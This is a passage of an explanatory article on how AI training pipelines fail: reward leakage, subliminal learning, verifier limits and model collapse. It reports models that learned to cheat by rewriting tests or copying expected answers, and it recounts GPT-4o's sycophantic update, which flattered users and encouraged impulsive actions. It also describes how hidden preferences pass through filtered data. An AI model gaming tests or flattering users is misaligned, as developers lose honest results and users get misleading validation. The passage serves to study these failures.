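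The instructions for Nerdy called for playful language, which explains part of the difference. To find the rest, OpenAI compared outputs the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI didn't publish the share of outputs that mentioned creatures or how much the reward raised their scores.

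OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. OpenAI infers that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other behaviour, which is plausible because the same weights produce responses with and without the instructions.

According to OpenAI, habits can also pass to later models through supervised fine-tuning, because developers sometimes reuse outputs from reinforcement learning as training examples. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI inferred the effect of these examples, since it reports no comparison with a model trained without them.

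OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered out training data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality, so the habit clearly no longer depended on it. It is less clear whether the habit came through the fine-tuning data, because OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning used the faulty reward. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction is never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

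OpenAI learned about the goblins from users and employees, not from a drop in test scores. Once it knew which words to look for, it could filter the data. GPT-5.5 also generated some of the synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, so any creature words the filter missed could have reached that model too.

### Cheating learned from a teacher

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, studied what happens when the teacher cheats in a few of those outputs. They turned the Countdown number puzzle into a programming task with two files. One contains the numbers, the target and a blank for the solution, and the other contains the test. A model can solve the puzzle, or it can edit either file so that the test passes without a correct solution. The proxy reward is for passing the test, and the true reward is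 for correctly solving the original puzzle.

OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 190 of these (roughly 1.2%) were cheats. The model occasionally cheated on puzzles it couldn't solve, and for those puzzles the filter kept the cheats and discarded the honest failures.

The researchers first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, and two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the other six on o4-mini's solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. None of the six had cheated without the fine-tuning, but Gupta and Joshi count two that learned to cheat after it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In both, cheating started near zero, peaked at 80% to 90% of attempts during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated.

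The examples may also have taught a particular method of cheating. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated, it almost always rewrote the test. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on its own changed the target number instead. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that a model can exploit a verifier's flaw only if it sometimes produces the output that triggers the flaw. A few fine-tuning examples can teach the model to produce that output.

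Khalifa and colleagues tested the effect of the proportion of cheats by making sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Models trained on sets with more cheats started cheating earlier. Llama-3.2-3B, which had mostly not cheated before, eventually cheated about 80% of the time after training on any of the three sets. The 5% set contained 100 cheats, fewer than the original data, so for these small models the proportion seems to matter more than the number.

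Cheating also spread to other tasks. After reinforcement learning on the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote programs for HumanEval, with some of the tests visible. Of the programs that passed the visible tests, a monitoring model flagged 38% as cheats, up from 3% for the original model. These cheats worked differently from those on the puzzles, for example by copying expected answers from the visible tests. The monitor agreed only moderately to substantially with human annotators, so the exact shares are uncertain.

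Removing the cheats before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of puzzles correctly, more than with any other remedy the researchers tried. This worked because a short program can check a puzzle solution exactly. A developer who had such a check for every task would have filtered with it from the start.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

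A model can pick up some of another model's traits from training data that a word filter and a correctness check would both accept. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and named it subliminal learning. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format, then fine-tuned a copy of the same model on the rest, without the instruction about owls. According to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Code and worked mathematics solutions also carried preferences. The researchers also fine-tuned a teacher to behave badly in many situations, and it passed on this behaviour through numbers even after they removed those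 with negative associations.

Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with different starting weights. Their explanation concerns a teacher whose weights differ slightly from those of the starting model, and a simplified version is short. Let d be the teacher's change in weights. On the training prompts, this shifts the outputs by about Jd, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each weight. A student with the same starting weights has the same J. If it takes a small step of gradient descent to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

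d · JᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument gives only the direction of a small step, so we can't use it to predict whether a student will noticeably prefer owls.

In most experiments, the teacher's preference comes from an instruction rather than a change to its weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that this instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activations. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing, students acquired almost none of the preference. Ordinary fine-tuning on the numbers the teacher wrote gave the student a similar vector. For four animals,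 including raccoons and frogs, adding the vector never made the original model name the animal, and students didn't acquire those preferences either.

The links between animals and numbers may be accidents of a particular model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy model as teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened it if meaningful associations, such as one between cats and the number nine, carried the preference. Their results only partly support Blank and colleagues, because training a single vector on the teacher's numbers transferred the preference well when the teacher had been biased with a vector, but not when it had been instructed.

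A shared starting model greatly helps habits pass from one model to another, but it is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models and compared them with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and the median increase in the probability of the target animal among those students.

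| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The results in all four rows are far above chance. But in Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after training long enough to harm the student's general language ability.

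Tang and colleagues also tested whether number frequencies alone could pass on the preference. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same overall frequencies but no connection to the prompt or to one another. These draws produced 40% to 92% of the original effect between identical models in Pythia, and 5% to 36% in OLMo. In some models, then, much of the hidden preference passes through an ordinary distribution shift that is too small for a reader to notice.

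### Faithful paraphrases

Number lists are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A judge rejected any paraphrase that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 for faithfulness, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. They then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. They also trained a control model on paraphrases from a model without the animal instruction.

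The preference for dolphins was 19.1 percentage points higher than in the control, and the preference for eagles 11.1 points higher. Elephants and wolves gained less than 3 points, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

Gisler and colleagues then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults to dolphins, including one that called them vicious bullies. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, and with eagles the rise was 12.8 points. Paraphrases of the same insults by the uninstructed model had no significant effect, so the mention of dolphins alone doesn't explain the result. A second judge found softened or reversed insults in fewer than 0.5% of the accepted paraphrases. But no people checked the paraphrases systematically, and subtle differences in meaning could have survived.

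Skills can also pass through ordinary text. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in words, then filtered its answers to general instructions. A student model trained on the filtered answers counted letters better than one trained on answers from a model without the extra training.

### The dispute over fine-tuning methods

Most of these experiments on open models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and learns a correction:

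W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

B and A are narrow matrices, r is their shared dimension, called the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 trains about 66,000.

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists at different ranks. Transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks, peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Transfer was also sensitive to the system prompt. They trained one student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but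 in only 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt.

Blank and colleagues likewise found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. They found that it also required an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the update to each weight. With plain gradient descent, a few very large gradients outweighed the small, consistent ones that carried the preference.

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found that neither condition was necessary. They biased the teacher with a trained steering vector, and students acquired the bias under full fine-tuning and, in separate runs, with plain gradient descent. Tang and colleagues combined full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent in Pythia-160M and still saw transfer. Both results rule out a general requirement, but neither settles what happens in the original setting, because a trained vector gives a stronger signal than an instruction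 and Pythia-160M is very small.

In November 2026, Feng, Springer and colleagues revisited that setting in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, and it was far too low for the smallest ranks. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer no longer peaked at middle ranks but fell steadily as rank rose. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

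Repeating a small dataset did not make up for having fewer distinct examples: after 40 passes over 10,000 lists, high-rank students still showed less of the preference than students that had seen 25,800 lists twice. Feng and colleagues suggest that a flexible model can memorise a small dataset, whereas a restricted model, or one with too much data to memorise, learns the simpler rule behind the data, which includes the preference. In support of this, high-rank students acquired the preference about as strongly as rank-8 students when penalties kept their weight changes small.

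These are close to upper estimates, because Feng and colleagues reported each student at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, excluding only rates that made its answers incoherent. More data may not always increase transfer. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found settings in which it did not.

Nief and colleagues' negative result for full fine-tuning holds at the scale they tested, but it appears to depend on the amount of data rather than on LoRA itself. The result is therefore less reassuring for developers, who often fine-tune on far more than 10,000 examples. The Think version of Olmo 3, for instance, learned from about 2.3 million, though these came from other model families, which should weaken the effect. The risk is greater when a developer trains a new version from the same base model on an earlier version's outputs.

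### Passing on a preference by selection alone

The biased model doesn't have to write the data. Feng and colleagues also tested logit-linear selection, a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that takes pairs of better and worse answers from an existing dataset. For each pair, a model computes how much an instruction to love owls would raise its relative preference for the better answer:

w = [log p(better | owls) − log p(worse | owls)] − [log p(better) − log p(worse)]

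The developer keeps the pairs with the highest w and trains a student on them with DPO. Although the selection changed no answer or label, students came to favour owls. A KL penalty is the usual defence against overoptimisation, but in this experiment a stronger penalty made the hidden preference easier to pass on. On one dataset, students barely acquired the preference with a DPO penalty strength of β = 0.02, while raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened it at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning.

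Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. Because selecting data can also pass on a preference, the record would need to include the models that chose the data as well.

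## Why good scores for each component can mislead

Developers usually test the parts of a training process separately. They check how well a reward model ranks answers, how many errors a verifier catches, how realistic the synthetic data looks and how accurate the trained model is on average. All of these scores can be good while the process as a whole makes the model worse.

### Accuracy on the wrong outputs

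A reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how useful a reward model is for reinforcement learning, because a policy learns only from differences in score among the answers it generates.

In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number for each possible answer, and there is no KL penalty. Small training steps then raise the average true reward at a rate proportional to

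Σ p(x)² (q(x) − q̄) (r(x) − r̄)

where p(x) is the probability that the policy writes answer x, q(x) is the answer's true reward and r(x) is its score. The averages q̄ and r̄ are taken over the policy's own answers. If all the answers the policy is likely to write get almost the same score, r(x) − r̄ is close to zero for each of them and the policy hardly changes.

Suppose a policy writes poor, fair and good answers a third of the time each, and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score the answers from 0 to 1:

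| Answer | True reward | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor | 1 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| Fair | 2 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Good | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |

A ranks all six pairs correctly, while B gets one wrong. Yet the true reward at first rises 40 times as fast with B, because A uses nearly its whole range to separate gibberish from everything else. With enough training, however, A would lead the policy to write only good answers, while B would lead it to write only fair ones, returning the average true reward to its starting value of 2. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would avoid A's slow start, but dividing by a small number also magnifies random errors in the scores.

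Razin and colleagues prove a related limit for language models in general. The time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to 1/v^(1/3), where v is the variance of the scores across the starting policy's answers. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times higher.

They tested the idea by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, and using another reward model, ArmoRM, as a substitute for the true reward. They fitted five proxy reward models to different mixtures of answer pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and model answers, and from the policy itself. They made a sixth proxy by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing any ranking. They put all the rewards on the same scale before comparing them.

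| Reward model | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Variance on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% policy pairs | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.616 |
| 50% policy pairs | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 25% policy pairs | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 |
| 0% policy pairs | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
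| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

A developer who tested the five fitted models on UltraFeedback answers would choose the one that was worst on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this combination of scores worked poorly for training and tended to cause overoptimisation. Training on the perfectly accurate proxy with small gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy worked better than training on the true reward, although gains from the proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse.

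After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The average of the two measures had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general, because the researchers tested only a handful of reward models and had deliberately made one of them accurate but slow. Accuracy matters more in best-of-n selection, where only the ranking counts, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

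### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models, which scored 90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4 on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures accuracy. Which model raised the true reward most depended on the policy, and the most accurate model was not always the best. The lowest-scoring model had the highest reward variance with every policy, and training with it produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned. But because the model was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise by a correspondingly large amount. Its low RewardBench score was therefore a useful warning, even though the benchmark couldn't identify the best reward model.

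Studies of verifiers give a similar picture. According to Gupta and Joshi, one that does find a link is *VerifyBench*, which tests judges that compare an answer with a reference. Judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse than it had been before training, while those at 92% or more improved it. Two other comparisons found much less connection:

- xVerify, a trained verifier, is far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify, but using it as the reward improved results by only 0.8 points.
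- A judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models, yet it trained better policies.

The gain from xVerify may be small because of the kind of errors it removed. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which does less harm in training than accepting wrong ones. These results support using a benchmark to rule out bad verifiers, but they give little reason to prefer one good verifier over another that scores a few points lower.

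### A verifier that falls behind the generator

Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier rejected a smaller share of wrong answers as generators got stronger. The result comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 models solved problems and judged one another's solutions without seeing the reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. To make the comparison fair, the study used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake.

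The paper attributes the fall to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious slips, while a strong model's wrong solution tends to follow consistently from one early mistake. A separate language model checked the solutions and found fewer obvious errors in those from stronger generators. The verifier and the stronger generator are both Qwen models, so shared misconceptions may explain part of this particular fall, but they can't explain the whole pattern, because it held for nearly all 15 verifiers.

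Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and rejects 68% of wrong ones, and the generator's error rate then falls from 40% to 20%. If the verifier's rejection rate stayed the same, wrong answers would fall from 17.6% to 7.4% of the accepted data. If the rejection rate dropped to 17%, wrong answers would make up 17.2% of the accepted data, which would be hardly any cleaner than before. A developer who had measured the verifier on the old generator would still expect 7.4%.

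Verifiers also reject correct answers more often on harder problems. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same study, verifiers rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% of those to the hardest quarter. Verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results, and Zhou and colleagues found a mistake in the verifier's own solution in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems.

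The fall from 0.68 to 0.17 compares different generators, not one policy at successive stages of training. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how often a policy produces exploitable errors as reinforcement learning proceeds. Still, the fall is another reason to distrust error rates measured before training, besides a policy's ability to learn which features trigger a false reward.

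### Parts that pass separately

Suppose half of all fatal crashes happen at night. Drunk drivers cause half of the night crashes and a tenth of the day crashes, so they cause 30% overall. A generator that draws the time of day and the cause independently can match both totals exactly, but in its data drunk drivers will cause 30% of crashes both by night and by day. A marginal test, which compares one variable at a time, would miss this error, but a joint test, which compares whole records, could detect the missing relationship.

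Rafe and Das (2026), in *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, ran both kinds of test on synthetic versions of 110,001 US fatal crash records. One generator, a Gaussian copula, reproduces each variable's distribution and the rank correlations between pairs of variables, but can lose more complicated relationships. Its records passed the marginal tests for weather, light, type of area and injury severity. The joint test gave a p-value of 0.105, so a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

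Rafe and Das call this result borderline and suspect that the generator distorted relationships between variables. The evidence for this is weak, because the marginal test for weather gave a p-value of 0.13, almost as low as the joint test's, and the joint test also covered variables that had no marginal test. A second generator, based on decision trees, failed every test, but its single-variable distributions were off by 13% to 35%, so checking each variable separately would have revealed the problem. The audit shows how to run a joint test but doesn't contain a clear case where only the joint test found a fault.

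Zhou and colleagues give a clearer example of how one component's value depends on another. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B. After GPT-4o had filtered both models' solutions, the gap was only 2.5 points, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's errors. A developer who compared the two generators without the filter would greatly overestimate how much the larger one improves the filtered results. A verifier's value also depends on the generator. Replacing a small verifier with GPT-4o helped little when the generator was strong, because both verifiers missed most of its errors.

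### Realistic data that adds nothing

A generator can produce perfectly realistic data by copying its training examples, but a model that already has those examples learns little from the copies. Simionescu and Costa (2026), in *Beyond Realism*, therefore measure how much generated data helps compared with more real data. They train a classifier on a set of real examples, then train it again with extra real examples, and again with the same number of generated ones instead. They test all three versions on separate real data and calculate

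utility = gain from the generated data / gain from the extra real data

If the classifier scores 80% at first, 84% with extra real data and 81% with generated data, the utility is 0.25.

In a controlled test, Simionescu and Costa replaced a growing share of the generated data with copies of the original training examples. Similarity, which measures how thoroughly real and generated examples mix among their nearest neighbours, rose with the share of copies, while utility fell. Both trends were perfectly consistent in the default setting, but the fall in utility was less regular with other classifiers. The trends are reported as rank correlations, which show the direction of the change but not its size.

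Training a classifier on generated data alone would not reveal copying, because copies are as useful for training as the original examples. In one task, two methods of creating artificial data points both scored a perfect 1.0 on this test, but their utilities were 0.41 and 0.73. The method with the higher utility could place new points beyond the lines joining existing ones, while the other only placed them along those lines.

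Image generators showed a similar mismatch on CIFAR-10. A small version of StyleGAN2 ranked third on FID, which measures statistical closeness to real images, but had a utility of zero. The generator with the highest utility ranked fourth on FID. These results are specific to the classifier and amount of real data used. Utility becomes meaningless when extra real data brings almost no gain, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero.

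### Losses hidden in an average

An average can hide losses on individual problems, as in the majority-vote training, where models learned 0.7% of problems and, in Gupta and Joshi's word, "lost" 21.6%. The original paper, *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, calls a problem degraded if the model's accuracy started at 50% or more and fell by over 20 points, so a fall from 90% to 65% counts. It counts a problem as learned only if accuracy rises from below 15% to at least 50%, which excludes a rise from 20% to 90%. These definitions make the comparison look more lopsided than it is.

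Most of the damage was in one model, Llama-3.2-3B, on MATH-500. Its performance degraded on 53.8% of problems and 0.2% were learned, compared with 0.8% and 0.4% for Qwen3-4B. Yet the paper reports that Llama's average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

Accuracy on the degraded problems fell by 63 points on average, and the few newly learned problems were the only group that improved. If the overall average covered the same answers, it would have fallen sharply. The overall average and the group results must therefore come from different samples or different stages of training, so the study is weak evidence of how much an average can hide.

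Filtering can produce a dataset that is 99.2% correct while removing most of the rare questions, and the resulting loss of accuracy can go unnoticed in testing. Suppose 40 of 1,000 test questions are about the law of small countries, and accuracy on them falls from 60% to 45%. The overall score drops by only 0.6 points, well within its margin of error of about 2 points. Reporting the 40 questions separately would show the fall, but with a margin of error of about 15 points, the developer could easily dismiss it as chance. A test therefore needs a larger share of questions from small categories than would occur naturally.

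### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered people but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

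The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that user ratings had probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

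Changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main reward and 2 points higher on user ratings. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings have a weight of 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. Now suppose two changes each move 0.1 of the weight from the main reward to user ratings. With either change alone, the flattering answer still scores 0.1 points lower, but with both, it scores 0.2 points higher.

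OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who received the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on measures such as thumbs ratings and users' preferences between answers, so the test could favour agreeable answers for the same reason as the new reward. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy.

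Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began returning to the previous version the next day.

OpenAI published no experiment separating the effects of the changes, so its explanation of the cause remains tentative. It is clearer why the tests missed the problem: OpenAI evaluated the complete model, but no formal test measured the behaviour that had changed. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results look good.

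### What an end-to-end test needs

An end-to-end test runs the whole process, from generation through filtering to training, and then measures the resulting model on independent real data. The developer must not train any model involved, including the verifier, on this data. If the developer has used the test to choose among many versions of the process, the final measurement needs another set of such data. Otherwise the chosen version will tend to look better than it is, just as the highest-scoring of many answers does.

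The developer also needs baselines to compare the result with. Training the same model without the synthetic data shows whether the data helps at all, and training it on an equally large random sample of unfiltered outputs shows whether the filter helps. Where enough real data exists, Simionescu and Costa's comparison with an equal amount of extra real data shows how much of the possible gain the synthetic data provides.

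The test should last as long as the planned training, including repeated rounds of generation, because many of the failures appear late. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the verifier's false positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs at the start and the end. They also recommend tracking a trusted measure of correctness alongside the training reward, repeating runs with different random seeds, and breaking results down by problem and category. For open-ended tasks, the developer should measure variety as well as quality. People should also talk to the finished model without a fixed list of questions, because at OpenAI only the testers suspected something that the formal tests had missed.

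All this is expensive, especially for a large model. A developer can try the process on a smaller model first, but the results may not carry over to the larger one. Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model for one policy may not be the best for another.

Component scores are still useful because they take little compute and can help explain why a full run failed. If the training reward hardly rises, the reward model may be giving nearly equal scores to everything the policy writes. If the reward rises but quality doesn't, the developer should check the reward model's accuracy on the policy's latest outputs. Low utility with high similarity suggests that the generator is copying. A very low component score can also make a full run unnecessary, as with the judges in *VerifyBench* that made policies worse.

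These checks work best on fresh outputs from the model being trained. Having people label a few hundred of them costs far less than another training run, and the same labels can help correct a judge's average score.

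## What mixing real data into training does

Besides testing a model on independent real data, a developer can train on it, which limits how far a filter can move the data. In the earlier example, the verifier accepts 86% of answers to common questions and 32% of answers to rare ones, and the rare share falls from 10% to 0.6% in three rounds. Suppose that half of each round's training data is now real, with the correct 10% of rare questions, and that the other half is filtered output from the latest model. If a share s of the model's questions are rare, the next model's share is

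s′ = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.32s / (0.32s + 0.86(1 − s))

Starting from 10%, the share goes

10.0% → 7.0% → 6.4% → 6.2%

and then stays at 6.2%. Setting s′ equal to s gives 0.54s² − 0.727s + 0.043 = 0, which has only one solution between 0 and 1, at s = 0.062. At that point the filter cuts the rare share of the synthetic half to 2.4%, and the average of 2.4% and 10% is 6.2%. The share settles there from any starting point, so real data would also partly restore a model whose rare share had already fallen to 0.6%. It would not bring the share back to 10%, because the filter acts again in every round.

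Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't change the result. A different proportion does:

| Real share of each round's data | Rare share in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 25% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 75% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 9.4% |

If the model learns its training data exactly, mixing in real data limits a filter's bias but doesn't remove it. Each kind of output keeps at least its share of the real data multiplied by the fraction of the mixture that is real. For example, if rare questions make up 10% of the real data and half the mixture is real, they can't fall below 5% of the model's output, however harsh the filter is.

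### Human preferences with real data in every round

Ferbach and colleagues prove similar results for repeated selection by human preference, where a person picks one of K candidates. Let λ be the number of selected synthetic examples for each real one, and let the process start from the real distribution. In every later round, the average of e^(r(x)) exceeds its average in the real data by at least

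λ/(1 + λ)³ × ((K − 1)/K) × (variance of e^(r(x))) / (maximum of e^(r(x)))

with the variance taken over the real data. The model therefore still moves towards what people like. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), it can move only a limited distance:

KL(model‖real data) ≤ −log(1 − λ(K − 1))

The proof uses the fact that picking one of K candidates multiplies an output's probability by at most K. Suppose no output is more than M times as common in the model as in the real data. After the next round, none can be more than (1 + λKM)/(1 + λ) times as common. Repeating this step gives a limit of 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)), and the logarithm of that limit is the bound.

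The condition on λ means the synthetic share of the data must be below 1/K, or 25% with four candidates, as on Midjourney. The bound is 0.41 at a 10% share and 1.39 at 20%, and it grows without limit as the share approaches 25%.

A process can also stay stable outside this condition. In the earlier example of two equally good styles, the preferred style's share approached 100% when K was very large. If half of each round's data were real, that share would settle at 64%, although the theorem gives no bound for that case.

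Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a mixture that was one-third synthetic. They again rewarded the classifier's confidence, which had unbalanced the classes when they trained only on selected images. With real images in every round, the ten classes kept roughly equal shares, and FID changed much less than it had without them. The average reward rose and then levelled off. They kept one in 20 of the generated images. If each image entered one comparison, K was 20 and the theorem would have required a synthetic share below 5%, so this run was also well outside the guarantee.

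### How much real data is enough without a filter

If a developer keeps every output, the amount of real data needed depends on whether the synthetic errors are random or consistent. Let ρ be the real share of each round's data, and suppose that generation shifts the outputs by b, always in the same direction. If the model's bias is B, the next model's bias is (1 − ρ)(B + b), which settles at

B = b(1 − ρ)/ρ

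The long-run bias equals one round's shift if half the training data is real, and nine times that shift if only 10% is real. Low-temperature decoding causes such a shift even without a filter. At a temperature of 0.5, an item that makes up 10% of real data would settle at 5.1% of a training mixture that is half real.

Finite samples from an unbiased generator cause errors that average out, so b is zero and much less real data is enough. Turgeman and Tirer study this case for normal distributions. Each round adds a batch of real and synthetic samples to the old data, and the developer refits the model without knowing which samples are real. They prove that the estimate converges to the truth exactly when the following sum is infinite:

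Σ (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all the data)

With batches of equal size, the second factor is roughly 1/t in round t. Any fixed share of real data is enough for the estimate to converge, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. The share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. A share of 1/log t still lets the estimate converge, but 1/√t shrinks too fast and leaves a permanent error.

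Convergence can still be extremely slow. Suppose the current estimate is off by d. The new batch has a weight of about 1/t and is off by (1 − ρ)d on average, so including it multiplies the old error by 1 − ρ/t. Over many rounds, the old error shrinks as t^(−ρ), while ordinary sampling error shrinks as t^(−1/2). If more than half of each batch is real, the old error shrinks faster than sampling error, and synthetic data raises the squared error only by a constant factor. If less than half is real, the old error dominates. Halving the squared error then takes 32 times as much data when 10% is real, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when 1% is.

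The estimate can also get worse before it improves. In Turgeman and Tirer's simulation, the squared error first rose by 25% when 10% of the data was real, and by 62% when 1% was.

Turgeman and Tirer also retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10. Whenever the batches included a fixed share of real images, FID stayed better than at the start, and a larger real share gave better results. With a large synthetic share, though, FID eventually stopped improving, which the theory doesn't predict. They suspect that their simple model and training method caused this.

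*Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism*, from King's College London, reports that a single outside data point can prevent collapse. The underlying research, published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026, covers exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the normal and Poisson distributions. The preprint, *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), analyses a retraining loop that discards old data. Each round uses M samples from the model and m from an outside source, so the "single" data point is one per round.

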